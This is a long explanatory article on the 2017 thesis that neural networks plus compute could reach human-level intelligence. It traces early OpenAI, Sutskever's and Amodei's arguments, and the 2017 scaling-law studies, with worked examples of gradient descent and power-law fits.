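# The 2017 thesis that neural networks alone could reach human-level intelligence, and OpenAI's early research

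## Neural networks and OpenAI before 2017

The 2017 thesis is the claim that trained neural networks, given enough computing power, can reach human-level intelligence without being combined with another kind of system. Its chief advocates that year included Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, researchers at OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Most researchers in the field thought that neural networks would need other components. In its broad form, the thesis is that the first human-level system will be a neural network, but that researchers still have to find some of the learning methods. The strict form is that known methods will be enough once computing power and data increase. OpenAI calls its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

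OpenAI did not begin with so much faith in computing power. As late as February 2016 Sutskever ranked it below new ideas.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, built from units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple curve to produce one output. The first layer holds the input, each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* uses a common teaching example, reading handwritten digits. Its images are 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 brightness values. The last layer can have ten units, one per digit, and the digit with the highest output is the network's answer.

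To train a network to recognize handwritten digits, a programmer collects images labeled with the right answers and uses a procedure called gradient descent to find the weights. Writing exact rules by hand is difficult because a rule such as "a 9 has a loop at the top" has many exceptions. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains that gradient descent depends on smoothness. The perceptron, an early kind of unit, gave 1 if its weighted sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change to one weight could flip its output and disrupt the rest of the network. If a smooth curve such as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) replaces the threshold, a small change in a weight produces a small and predictable change in the output, and the programmer can calculate which way to adjust each weight.

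Take a single unit with one weight and, to keep the sums short, no bias and no curve. The input is 2, the right answer is 3, and the weight w starts at 0.5, so the output is 1. Measure the error as the square of the miss: (2w − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2w − 3) × 2, which comes to −8, so raising the weight lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope by a small fraction, here 0.05:

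new w = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

The output is now 1.8 and the error 1.44. Another step takes the weight to 1.14 and the error to about 0.52, and the steps shrink as the weight approaches 1.5, where the error is zero. Real training adjusts millions of weights together this way, over many examples. A method called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass backwards through the layers.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. For each training example, every weight requires at least one multiplication in the forward pass and roughly two more in the backward pass, so the total grows with the number of weights times the number of examples. A digit reader with one middle layer of 30 units has 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 weights, and a laptop can train it in minutes. The network that made Sutskever's name in 2012 had 60 million. A researcher who wants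 a result within a week can use only as many weights as the machine can train in that time, and a faster machine can train more. Larger networks can represent more complicated relations between input and output, but only experiments can show whether training finds those relations.

### Where the training signal comes from

Labelled images are expensive because a person has to label them. Pre-training avoids most of that cost by first training a network on a large, general body of data before any particular task. Usually the network learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that the network picks up a great deal of knowledge this way and, separately, forms general procedures for working with patterns it meets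 later. In 2016 few people expected so much of text prediction. The broader term used then was unsupervised learning, which means any learning from data without labels.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in a game or a simulated room and receives a score, and gradient descent makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. A score is less useful for training than a label because it measures how well the agent did but doesn't show which action was responsible. If rewards are rare, an agent that starts with random moves may never earn one, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

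Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. A beginner plays against another beginner and wins about half its games, so it earns rewards often, and its opponents improve as it does. Nobody has to supply examples of good play, and the number of games depends only on the computing power available. However, self-play needs a contest with a clear winner, such as chess, so it doesn't suit tasks like keeping a company's accounts.

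### The rival idea

Symbolic AI programs instead store facts and rules as explicit symbols and draw conclusions by applying the rules. A program given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent can apply it correctly to any family, without training examples. It can also show its steps. A network that learns the same relation from examples may get unfamiliar cases wrong, and it is hard to tell why from its weights. But someone has to write the rules for a symbolic program, and nobody has managed to write good ones for interpreting sights and sounds.

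A related position is that machines should learn but also need innate structure, which is knowledge or machinery that designers build into a system before it learns anything. This might include some grasp of objects or causes. Animals support this view. Karpathy pointed out to Patel that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, an ability that comes from evolution and not from trial and reward. The disagreement is partly one of degree, because networks have built-in structure too. The convolutional networks that dominate image recognition apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, which builds in the assumption that a cat in the left corner is the same sort of thing as a cat in the right.

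### From the perceptron to AlphaGo

Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s, and the doubts that followed were partly mathematical. A perceptron outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A single perceptron with two inputs can't be made to output 1 only when exactly one input is on. With both off, the sum is 0, so the threshold must be at least 0. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold, so the two weights together exceed it as well, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind, including some much harder to prove, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A middle layer of units removes this obstacle, but nobody then had a good way to train one, and many readers took the book as a rejection of the whole approach. Money also played a part. In *One AI or Many?*, published in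 The Daily Papert, Papert retells the affair as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for the Defense Department's research funds, and he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White.

Backpropagation gave researchers a workable way to train networks with several layers in the 1980s, but neural networks remained marginal. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed hardware in his 2018 testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He argued that computers of the 1980s could run only tiny networks, which could not solve interesting problems. Brockman was speaking in hindsight and had a stake in the matter, but the events of 2012 fit his explanation.

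The test was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled images. Each program could name five categories per photograph, and its answer counted as an error if none was right. In 2012 a University of Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, which they had trained on graphics processors, chips that do many multiplications at once. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) gives its error rate as 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. With extra training data, the Toronto team reduced its error rate to 15.3%. The runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features, did no better than the previous year's winner. The table's figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the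 last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error rate at about 5%.

| Year | Winning entry | Error | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | no |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | no |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | yes |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | yes |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | yes |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | yes |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | yes |

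Researchers switched to deep convolutional networks within a year, and the vast majority of entries in the 2013 ImageNet competition used them. Besides computing power, AlexNet had needed the labelled images, the convolutional design, and a new training technique called dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them.

Translation came next, and it mattered because it seemed so different from vision. In 2014 several groups used large collections of paired sentences to train networks to translate, without the grammar rules or dictionaries that older systems relied on. Sutskever, by then at Google, built one of these systems with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. One network turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a second used that list to produce the translation word by word. Google moved its public translation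 service to neural networks in 2016. Brockman concluded that one technique was replacing many specialised ones. However, each trained network still did only one job, so a network trained to translate could not label a photograph.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, improved it by self-play, and trained a second network to judge who was ahead in a given position. During a game, a hand-written search procedure used the networks to decide which possible continuations to explore. AlphaGo was therefore a hybrid system, combining neural networks with hand-written symbolic parts, and believers in either school could cite it as support. Its 2017 successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without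 human games but still used search.

### OpenAI's first year

OpenAI grew out of worry about Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should get there first. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages from the later lawsuit between the two men and from OpenAI's own posts. That November Musk objected to a plan to announce $100 million in funding, because he thought it would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion instead and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

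On 11 December 2015, OpenAI announced that it was a non-profit that would publish its work, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer (OpenAI, 2015). It described the $1 billion as "committed", while Fortune (2015) described it as donated. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. The founders were enthusiastic about deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) but thought it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

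Musk privately told the new team that recruitment was its most important consideration. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founders' salaries by $100,000 each to counter rival offers. It also wanted computing power, and by September 2016 Altman had draft terms from Microsoft to buy $60 million worth of compute for $10 million.

There was less agreement on what to do with it all. Brockman recalled in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) that the technical plan of November 2015 had three broad points: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning, and gradually learn more complicated things. In June 2016 OpenAI (2016) published more definite goals, including a robot that does housework, an agent that follows complex instructions in ordinary language and asks when they are unclear, and a single agent that solves a wide variety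 of games. The founders added that "our current ideas will not be enough" for the long-term aim. A month later Sutskever, Amodei (who had only recently joined) and Altman invited applicants, in *Special projects* (2016), to work on detecting a secret AI breakthrough, winning programming contests, defending against AI-assisted hackers, and building a very large simulation full of long-lived agents.

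In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman recalled a group of about 15 people who found it hard to decide what specifically to work on. Karpathy has been more critical, telling Patel that the emphasis on games, which OpenAI shared with much of the field, was "a misstep". His own project, part of an OpenAI programme called Universe, had agents operate web pages by keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever received rewards. In his view, the project could not have worked until there were pre-trained language models to build on. He was speaking with nine years of hindsight, and no such models were available at the time.

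An email of 19 February 2016, which OpenAI (2024) released during its legal fight with Musk, is the plainest record of how the laboratory's research director then judged the relative importance of ideas and machines. Shortly after midnight, Musk had written that he was surprised at how long researchers were taking to "figure out concepts". He said it did not sound very hard, and that linking up a large number of deep networks seemed at least a key part of the answer. He also guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

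Sutskever replied that morning that solving concepts would not be enough. Unsupervised learning, transfer learning (applying what was learned on one task to another) and lifetime learning (continuing to learn over a whole working life) all remained unsolved, he said, and "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now". He wrote, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". Computers might also be too slow, he added, but nobody could tell. He thought that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of machines, though "very worth getting", played "a less important role".

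Sutskever, the research director, may have said some of this to calm an impatient backer, but it matches the goals published that June. It is compatible with the broad form of the thesis, since every problem on his list concerns learning and he proposes no symbolic machinery to solve them, but it plainly contradicts the strict form. By July 2017 he still thought several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

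## The argument as Sutskever and Amodei wrote it

Sutskever explained his new view in emails to Brockman and Musk, who was one of OpenAI's main donors, on 12 June and 12 July 2017. In June he asked for ten times as many graphics processors (GPUs) within two months. In July, under the subject line "The business of building AGI", he asked for 5,000 GPUs instead of 600, more staff, and an overwhelming lead in new chips.

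OpenAI released both emails in December 2024 to show that Musk, who was suing it, had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI himself. Musk had received the originals, so OpenAI could hardly have changed the wording without his noticing. Selection is a bigger concern, because OpenAI chose which emails to release and blacked out some passages. It was defending its need for capital, so it had strong reason to publish messages about the cost of computing and little reason to publish its researchers' doubts. The emails are therefore good evidence of what Sutskever told a donor, but weaker evidence of what the laboratory as a whole believed.

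### Why hardware would limit discovery

Sutskever thought people had misjudged how hard AI was because they usually judge a problem's difficulty by how long clever people have tried and failed to solve it. In his view, five years of progress had shown that the earliest and simplest ideas, neural networks, "were right all along" but had needed modern hardware to work.

He then made a point about patience. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers can't keep the details in their heads well enough to improve on it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model. He described this as a fact about human psychology more than about AI. But if the time is fixed, the largest useful experiment depends only on the machines:

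largest experiment = chips working together × speed of each chip × about 10 days

Even a good idea will look like a failure if the experiment is too small to show that it works. Sutskever compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

For years, only a small number of chips could work together on one experiment. A big cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once but did little to speed up any one of them. In June Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and he thought university groups had kept up with Google because a big cluster had been little help with that. By then, hundreds of chips could work on a single experiment. In July he cited a Facebook paper in which training sped up almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 256. At that rate, one GPU would need about seven years to do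 what 256 do in ten days. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to be competitive had become 10 to 100 times larger.

The general point about hardware is sound, but the figure of 7 to 10 days supports it less than it seems to. If researchers abandon longer runs and enlarge shorter ones, most serious experiments will take about that long, including the ones that fail, so breakthroughs will too, whatever caused them. (AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs.) He gave no data for the 95% in the email, and the figure fits poorly with his remark a month later that OpenAI was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". OpenAI was more careful in an analysis of training compute it published in 2018. It found that more compute led predictably to better performance in many areas, and that limits on running chips in parallel had held back the size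 of models. It also noted that researchers still made important breakthroughs with modest compute.

### The ideas Sutskever thought were missing

Sutskever did not tell Musk that OpenAI already knew how to build AGI. His July email lists gaps, mostly in the form of questions:

- How can a system use what it understands about one thing to learn another? His example was a system that learns to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems.
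- How do researchers build curious systems?
- How can a system discover the underlying causes of things, as a scientist does?
- How can it adapt to situations that its training did not cover, such as a request to apply a familiar concept in an unfamiliar setting?

The question about transfer had also been on his list in February 2016, when he expected answers to come more from top people than from big clusters. Now he wrote that "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found" if there is enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days.

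Much of the argument depends on that sentence. Sutskever called fast computers a necessary ingredient and said only that slow ones *may* have caused all past failures. Neither statement implies that fast computers will lead anyone to the missing ideas. He had one example of compute doing some of a researcher's work. Google had used about a hundred times the usual amount of compute to have a machine optimise the design of an image classifier. But that search tried variations on a kind of network people already understood, which is far from inventing something new, such as curiosity.

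His comparison with physics doesn't fill the gap in the argument either. He wrote that physicists would quickly work out how the universe works if they had a big enough accelerator. A bigger accelerator lets physicists test more ideas, but they still have to come up with those ideas. The Large Hadron Collider, the largest ever built, found the Higgs boson in 2012, nearly fifty years after theorists predicted it. By 2017 it had found nothing that explained dark matter.

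### Self-play as the source of difficulty

In June, Sutskever described self-play as "a key path to AGI", and in July he expected researchers to find the right algorithm by experimenting in a competitive simulation with many agents. The approach attracted him because opponents of equal ability never become too easy. His example was a group of children, who find one another's company challenging at any level of ability, and he thought the same would hold for a group of superintelligences. To stay ahead, each agent would have to keep getting smarter, "without bound".

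He called this getting "something out of nothing", since a game with simple rules can have an immensely complicated best strategy. OpenAI was training simulated ant-shaped robots to wrestle, hoping they would become dexterous. Language was also supposed to come from interaction between agents, and OpenAI was trying to get them to invent their own. Sutskever admitted this was still work in progress. The released text of the two emails does not propose learning from human writing, the method that later produced the largest gains.

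Whether self-play keeps producing harder problems depends on the game. Two programs that learn noughts and crosses this way soon play perfectly, draw every time and have nothing left to learn. In rock, paper, scissors, players can keep switching to a strategy that beats the opponent's latest one without ever improving. Wrestling and war games are much richer, but they reward skill at those particular games. Sutskever's own progress report warned that people could exploit OpenAI's Dota 2 program by playing in odd ways, even though it had just beaten the laboratory's best human tester at the video game. The program had trained against copies of itself, which presumably did not play like that.

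### Two explanations for the same failures

Before 2012 neural networks had disappointed people for decades. Sutskever's explanation was slow computers. A sceptic could answer that researchers also lacked ideas that no computer would supply. Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the two explanations:

new odds = old odds × (chance of failure if only hardware was lacking ÷ chance of failure if ideas were lacking too)

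Networks would have failed under either explanation, so both chances are close to 1. Their ratio is therefore about 1, and the long record of failure doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

The successes after 2012 are more informative. If vision had required a deep idea that nobody had yet had, faster chips should not have helped so much, so Sutskever's explanation became more plausible for images and translation. It was incomplete even there, since AlexNet had needed more than fast chips. The early successes also presumably came on tasks for which existing ideas were good enough, so they are a poor guide to the tasks that remained in 2017, which included every item on Sutskever's list.

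A better test would keep the method the same and change only the amount of data and computing. Amodei had run a similar test before he joined OpenAI.

### Amodei's experience with speech

Amodei trained as a biophysicist and came to AI in late 2014, when he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese search company Baidu. The group had plenty of data and GPUs, and its task was to build the best speech recognition system it could. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that he tried the obvious things. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and gave it new recordings so that it repeated the old ones less often. The results improved very consistently.

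Amodei attributed his discovery to beginner's luck and to his job. He only had to make the system work, whereas a young academic needs an idea that looks clever and new, unlike "make it bigger." At first he assumed that the pattern was peculiar to speech. Shortly before OpenAI started, he met Sutskever, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general. He said he saw it again in Dota and robotics between 2014 and 2017.

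This is better evidence than the history of failures, because Amodei kept the method mostly the same and varied each factor separately. But speech recognition is one narrow skill, and he conceded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024) that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". Robotics is also a doubtful case, and other researchers thought it counted against him. He replied that robots only lacked data, and that performance followed the usual pattern within the data available. He may have been right, but a data shortage that nobody knows how to fix is still an obstacle.

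An interview from July 2017 supports part of his later account. In Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei said that a speech system trained on 10,000 hours of American accents could work perfectly for Americans and terribly for British or Indian speakers. Training on a wider range of accents helped. So he was already thinking about the variety of data as well as the quantity, before any later success could have influenced his account.

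### "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis"

Amodei wrote his general argument in an internal memo with this title. He told Patel in 2023 that he had shown it to only a few people, partly because he had been reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept his early work on nuclear chain reactions secret. He added that he had never made it public but probably should, for historical reasons. The text does not seem to have been published since, so everything known about its contents comes from Amodei's memory.

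Amodei gave his fullest recent description of the memo in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He told Patel that, according to the memo, cleverness and new techniques don't "matter very much" and only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can "scale to the moon", and two matters of numerical stability, which he called normalization and conditioning. An objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. Predicting text scales because there is always more text and always something in it left to predict. The reward in reinforcement learning is another objective that scales.

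The list he gave in 2023 was somewhat different:

| Factor | 2023 account | 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | yes | yes |
| Size of the model | yes | no |
| Quantity of data | yes | yes |
| Quality of data | yes | yes, with breadth |
| Length of training | no | yes |
| Objective | yes | yes |
| Symmetries | yes | no |
| Numerical conditioning | yes | yes, with normalization |

In 2023 he had forgotten one item and remembered only that it was similar to conditioning, so it may well have been normalization. Most of the differences are harmless. For example, model size and length of training both add to compute.

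The omission of symmetries from the 2026 list matters more. Amodei used "symmetry" to mean an assumption about the data that designers build into a network, as they do in convolutional networks for images. The recurrent networks of the time, including LSTMs, treated every moment in a sequence alike, but they were bad at using information from the distant past. Amodei said that a network with the wrong structure does not work, or works very inefficiently, so designers have an important job. Someone who knew only the 2026 list would think the memo left designers less to do than Amodei remembered three years earlier.

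Conditioning is easiest to see with two weights. Suppose the error is w₁² + 100w₂², so the slopes are 2w₁ and 200w₂. With a step size of 0.005, gradient descent takes w₂ to zero at once but leaves w₁ at 99% of its old value, and halving w₁ takes 69 steps. Raising the step size to 0.02 makes matters worse, because w₂ then changes sign and triples in size at every step. Most of the compute is wasted because w₂ limits the step size and w₁ therefore moves slowly. Amodei's example of a remedy was Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

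In 2023, Patel asked whether the memo underrated new methods. He argued that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was a large improvement on the LSTM, and that scaling up LSTMs would not have produced the models of 2023. Amodei replied that compute "wants to be free" and that inventions like the transformer remove obstacles present in older designs.

It is reasonable to think of the transformer as removing an obstacle, since it lets a network directly use distant parts of a text. But this is too convenient as a defence of the hypothesis, because almost any invention looks like the removal of an obstacle once it has worked. To test the memo's claim, somebody would have to say beforehand which obstacles remain and how hard they will be to remove. Amodei said in 2023 that if much larger models stopped improving whatever their architecture, he would blame the objective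 of predicting the next word. But the objective is also on his list, so even that result would not contradict the list.

Amodei has never claimed to know why scaling works. He told Patel that it is almost entirely an empirical fact, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there is "nothing but inductive inference" to support the expectation that it will continue. His best guess is that language has a few very common patterns, such as nouns going with verbs, and a long tail of rarer, subtler ones, and that larger networks have room for more of the tail. As an invented example, suppose that failing to learn the k-th most common pattern adds 1/k² to the error. A network that has learned the first N patterns then has a remaining error of about 1/N. One that can learn ten times as many patterns has about a tenth of the error, and the improvement never suddenly stops.

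Amodei called this explanation pure speculation. If correct, it would account for smooth progress at predicting text, but it would not show that reasoning or scientific discovery lies along the same tail.

Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, published a similar argument in 2019 in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Amodei considers this basically the same hypothesis as his own. The two overlap, but Sutton gave search as much credit as learning. One of his main examples was chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search rather than a neural network. Sutton's argument against building in human knowledge does not imply that neural networks alone will reach human-level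 intelligence.

### When Amodei wrote the memo

Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but in the same 2026 conversation he told Patel, "When I wrote it GPT-1 had just come out". GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model of the kind that led to ChatGPT, came out in June 2018. In 2023 he had placed the memo perhaps just before or just after the transformer paper, which Google researchers released in June 2017.

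These two landmarks are a year apart, and GPT-1 is a transformer, so nobody could have seen its results before mid-2017. Amodei worked in the same laboratory as GPT-1's lead developer, Alec Radford, and could have seen early results months before publication. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he first saw GPT-1 results in 2017. Most of what he has said is consistent if he wrote the memo in late 2017 or early 2018. Without the document or its file date, the safest statement is that he wrote it between the summers of 2017 and 2018.

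The memo shows more foresight if Amodei wrote it before seeing GPT-1, because he would have been generalising from speech, games and robots. If he wrote it afterwards, he already had evidence that a network trained to predict text could do many other tasks with a little more training. He says this result convinced him about language.

Amodei has also given different dates for when he became confident. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he gained conviction sometime between 2014 and 2017. But he told the investment firm a16z that the moment came with GPT-2 in 2019, and he told Patel in 2026 that when he saw scaling in 2019, he put the odds at about 50/50. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he dated the recognition of the hypothesis to 2019 and 2020, and said that OpenAI's leaders accepted it while many people inside and outside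 the company did not.

The later dates are probably a better guide to when Amodei became confident. If so, the memo records a bold guess that he came to believe more firmly. He now runs Anthropic, a company whose value depends on scaling, so an early date could help his reputation. But he doesn't boast about his record, and he told Patel in 2023 that he had been right about some things and wrong about most.

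### Which form of the thesis they held

Sutskever's July email, like his email of February 2016, supports the broad form because the missing pieces he names are all methods of learning. He thought there might be a chance of AGI within a few years, but only "given the right algorithm", so he did not hold the strict form.

Amodei was even less committed in public that summer. He told Wiblin that statistical systems had "pretty decisively won" against systems of hand-written rules. He argued that any system that deals with the world has to start with statistics, because the senses deliver fuzzy information. A face, for example, never produces exactly the same pattern of light twice. But he also described neural networks guiding a logical reasoning engine. His friend Geoffrey Irving was working on programs in which a network chooses which known results to use in the next step of a mathematical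 proof. The network would supply the intuition, and the engine could guarantee that each step was valid.

That is a hybrid system, and under the 2017 thesis no such system is necessary. Amodei presented it as a possibility, not a prediction, and expected people in the field to count it as machine learning anyway. He also pointed out that humans do logic and mathematics with neural networks "at the bottom", which suggests that a network might learn to do them without a separate engine. He seems not to have settled the question. He thought reinforcement learning came closest to what intelligent agents do, but said he probably would not literally use even that to build a system as intelligent as a human.

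The memo, as Amodei remembers it, comes closest to the strict form, but it allows for changes of objective and, in the 2023 version, of architecture. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, had already named what the strict form describes "prosaic AGI" and treated it as a possibility worth preparing for. No 2017 document that is now public shows Sutskever or Amodei asserting the strict form outright.

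### The comparison with the brain

Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Sutskever gave a different reason for wanting so much hardware. According to Daily Sabah, he told the jury that progress in AI takes a big computer "because the brain is a big computer", with a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between them. He was explaining why OpenAI had begun to discuss becoming a for-profit company after a victory at Dota in August 2017. In the released emails, he mentioned the brain only to say that neural networks, like the brain, can do many calculations in parallel.

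Sutskever's testimony helped OpenAI, which was defending its need for capital, and Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) shows how large his financial interest in the company was. But Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that on the same day he described spending about a year collecting evidence that Altman had lied. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on either side's account. There is little reason to doubt that Sutskever wanted a very large computer in 2017, because he asked for one in the emails, but it is less certain that the size of the brain was his reason at the time.

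The comparison has the same weakness as the argument from past failures. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to one weight, the brain is more than a million times larger than AlexNet, which could explain why small networks fell short of human abilities. But the brain's wiring might matter as much as its size. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, a region that mainly coordinates movement. So a large number of neurons is not enough, and their arrangement must matter too.

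Later language models fit the comparison with the brain badly. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that models were perhaps 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the brain, counting synapses, and could still do many of the things people do. But they needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a person. A person encounters some hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while a model trains on hundreds of billions or trillions. Amodei said he had thought in terms of biological analogies five or six years earlier (about 2017 or 2018) and had since grown sceptical of them.

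The brain's size also can't be used to estimate how much computation training requires. Patel quoted a figure of 10¹⁴ operations for the brain, which makes sense as a rate per second. Over twenty years, that is about 6 × 10²² operations. He quoted an estimate of 10²⁵ for training GPT-4, roughly 160 times as many, though both men thought the system was still below human level. Part of the explanation may be that people do not start from nothing. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the brain begins with its regions already connected to its inputs and outputs, whereas a network begins with random weights. He suggested that pre-training lies somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. If so, counting an adult's synapses leaves out most of the process that produced them.

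Patel put a harder version of the problem to Amodei, based loosely on Sutton's views. He said that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so companies may have been scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that the difference between humans and models in sample efficiency, the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given skill, is a puzzle. He guessed that it probably doesn't matter, because trained models learn quickly from whatever a user gives them. Patel then asked why companies were still building so many practice environments. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to give the model enough variety to generalise, as he had seen happen with text between GPT-1 and GPT-2, rather than to teach each skill separately.

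## Laboratory results of 2017 that supported the thesis

Amodei had watched speech networks improve as he added layers and data, but he had not measured the effect carefully. In 2017 researchers at Google and at Baidu, his former employer, measured it, while Facebook found a way to train one network on hundreds of chips. Google also produced the transformer, and its sister laboratory DeepMind taught programs to play Go and chess without examples from human games. The Baidu paper and DeepMind's two programs appeared between October and December, too late to influence Sutskever's July email.

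### Error against data

For five years the standard training set for image recognition, ImageNet, had stayed at about a million photographs while chips became more powerful and networks larger. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tried 300 million in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. Google's software had labelled these images from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, it confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. The team trained a 101-layer convolutional network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set. They then trained each version further on smaller, cleaner collections to find objects in a photograph or trace their outlines.

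Each time the number of images roughly tripled, the scores rose by about the same amount, so performance grew with the logarithm of the data. On a standard test of object detection, adding the 300 million images to ImageNet raised the score from 34.3 to 37.4 out of 100. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, so training on about 250 times as much data eliminated one error in thirteen. Sun and colleagues called such gains "modest".

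Sun and colleagues found that larger networks made better use of the data. A 152-layer network gained 3 points on object detection, while a 50-layer one gained only 1.87. An earlier group had seen no further improvement at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks had been too small. They also thought their own figures were too low, because they had chosen their training settings from experience with a million images. They could not easily search for better settings, since a single run took two months on 50 GPUs.

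Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did the same kind of experiment at Baidu on four kinds of task, using about 50 years of GPU time. For each task they took a leading network design and a large data set, cut the data to as little as a thousandth, and doubled it step by step. At each step they looked for the network size that gave the lowest error on examples held back from training. The results followed a power law:

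error = a × (number of examples)^b

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results, and b is negative. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the remaining error. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent b | Error left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
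| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 81% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 86% | 36,000 times |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For text prediction, "error" measures how low a probability the network assigned to the character or word that actually came next. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so no amount of data may be enough to halve this error. Even so, a manager going by this table in December 2017 would have invested in images or speech rather than text. But the table doesn't show that text needs no labels, which makes it far easier to get 100 times more of it.

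Reducing error took larger networks as well as more data. The best network size for predicting words grew with the 0.69 power of the amount of data, so ten times the data needed a network about five times larger. Training that network on that data took roughly 50 times the compute and reduced error by 14%.

Baidu's other main finding was that changing a network's design or training method moved the whole curve up or down without making it steeper. Even two quite different recurrent networks (networks that read a text one word at a time) had almost the same exponent. But the curve was so shallow that a design that cut the error on word prediction by 10% would help as much as training on about five times as many words. The finding is therefore weaker support than it may seem for Amodei's view that cleverness matters little. Hestness and colleagues did not test the transformer, which had come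 out six months earlier.

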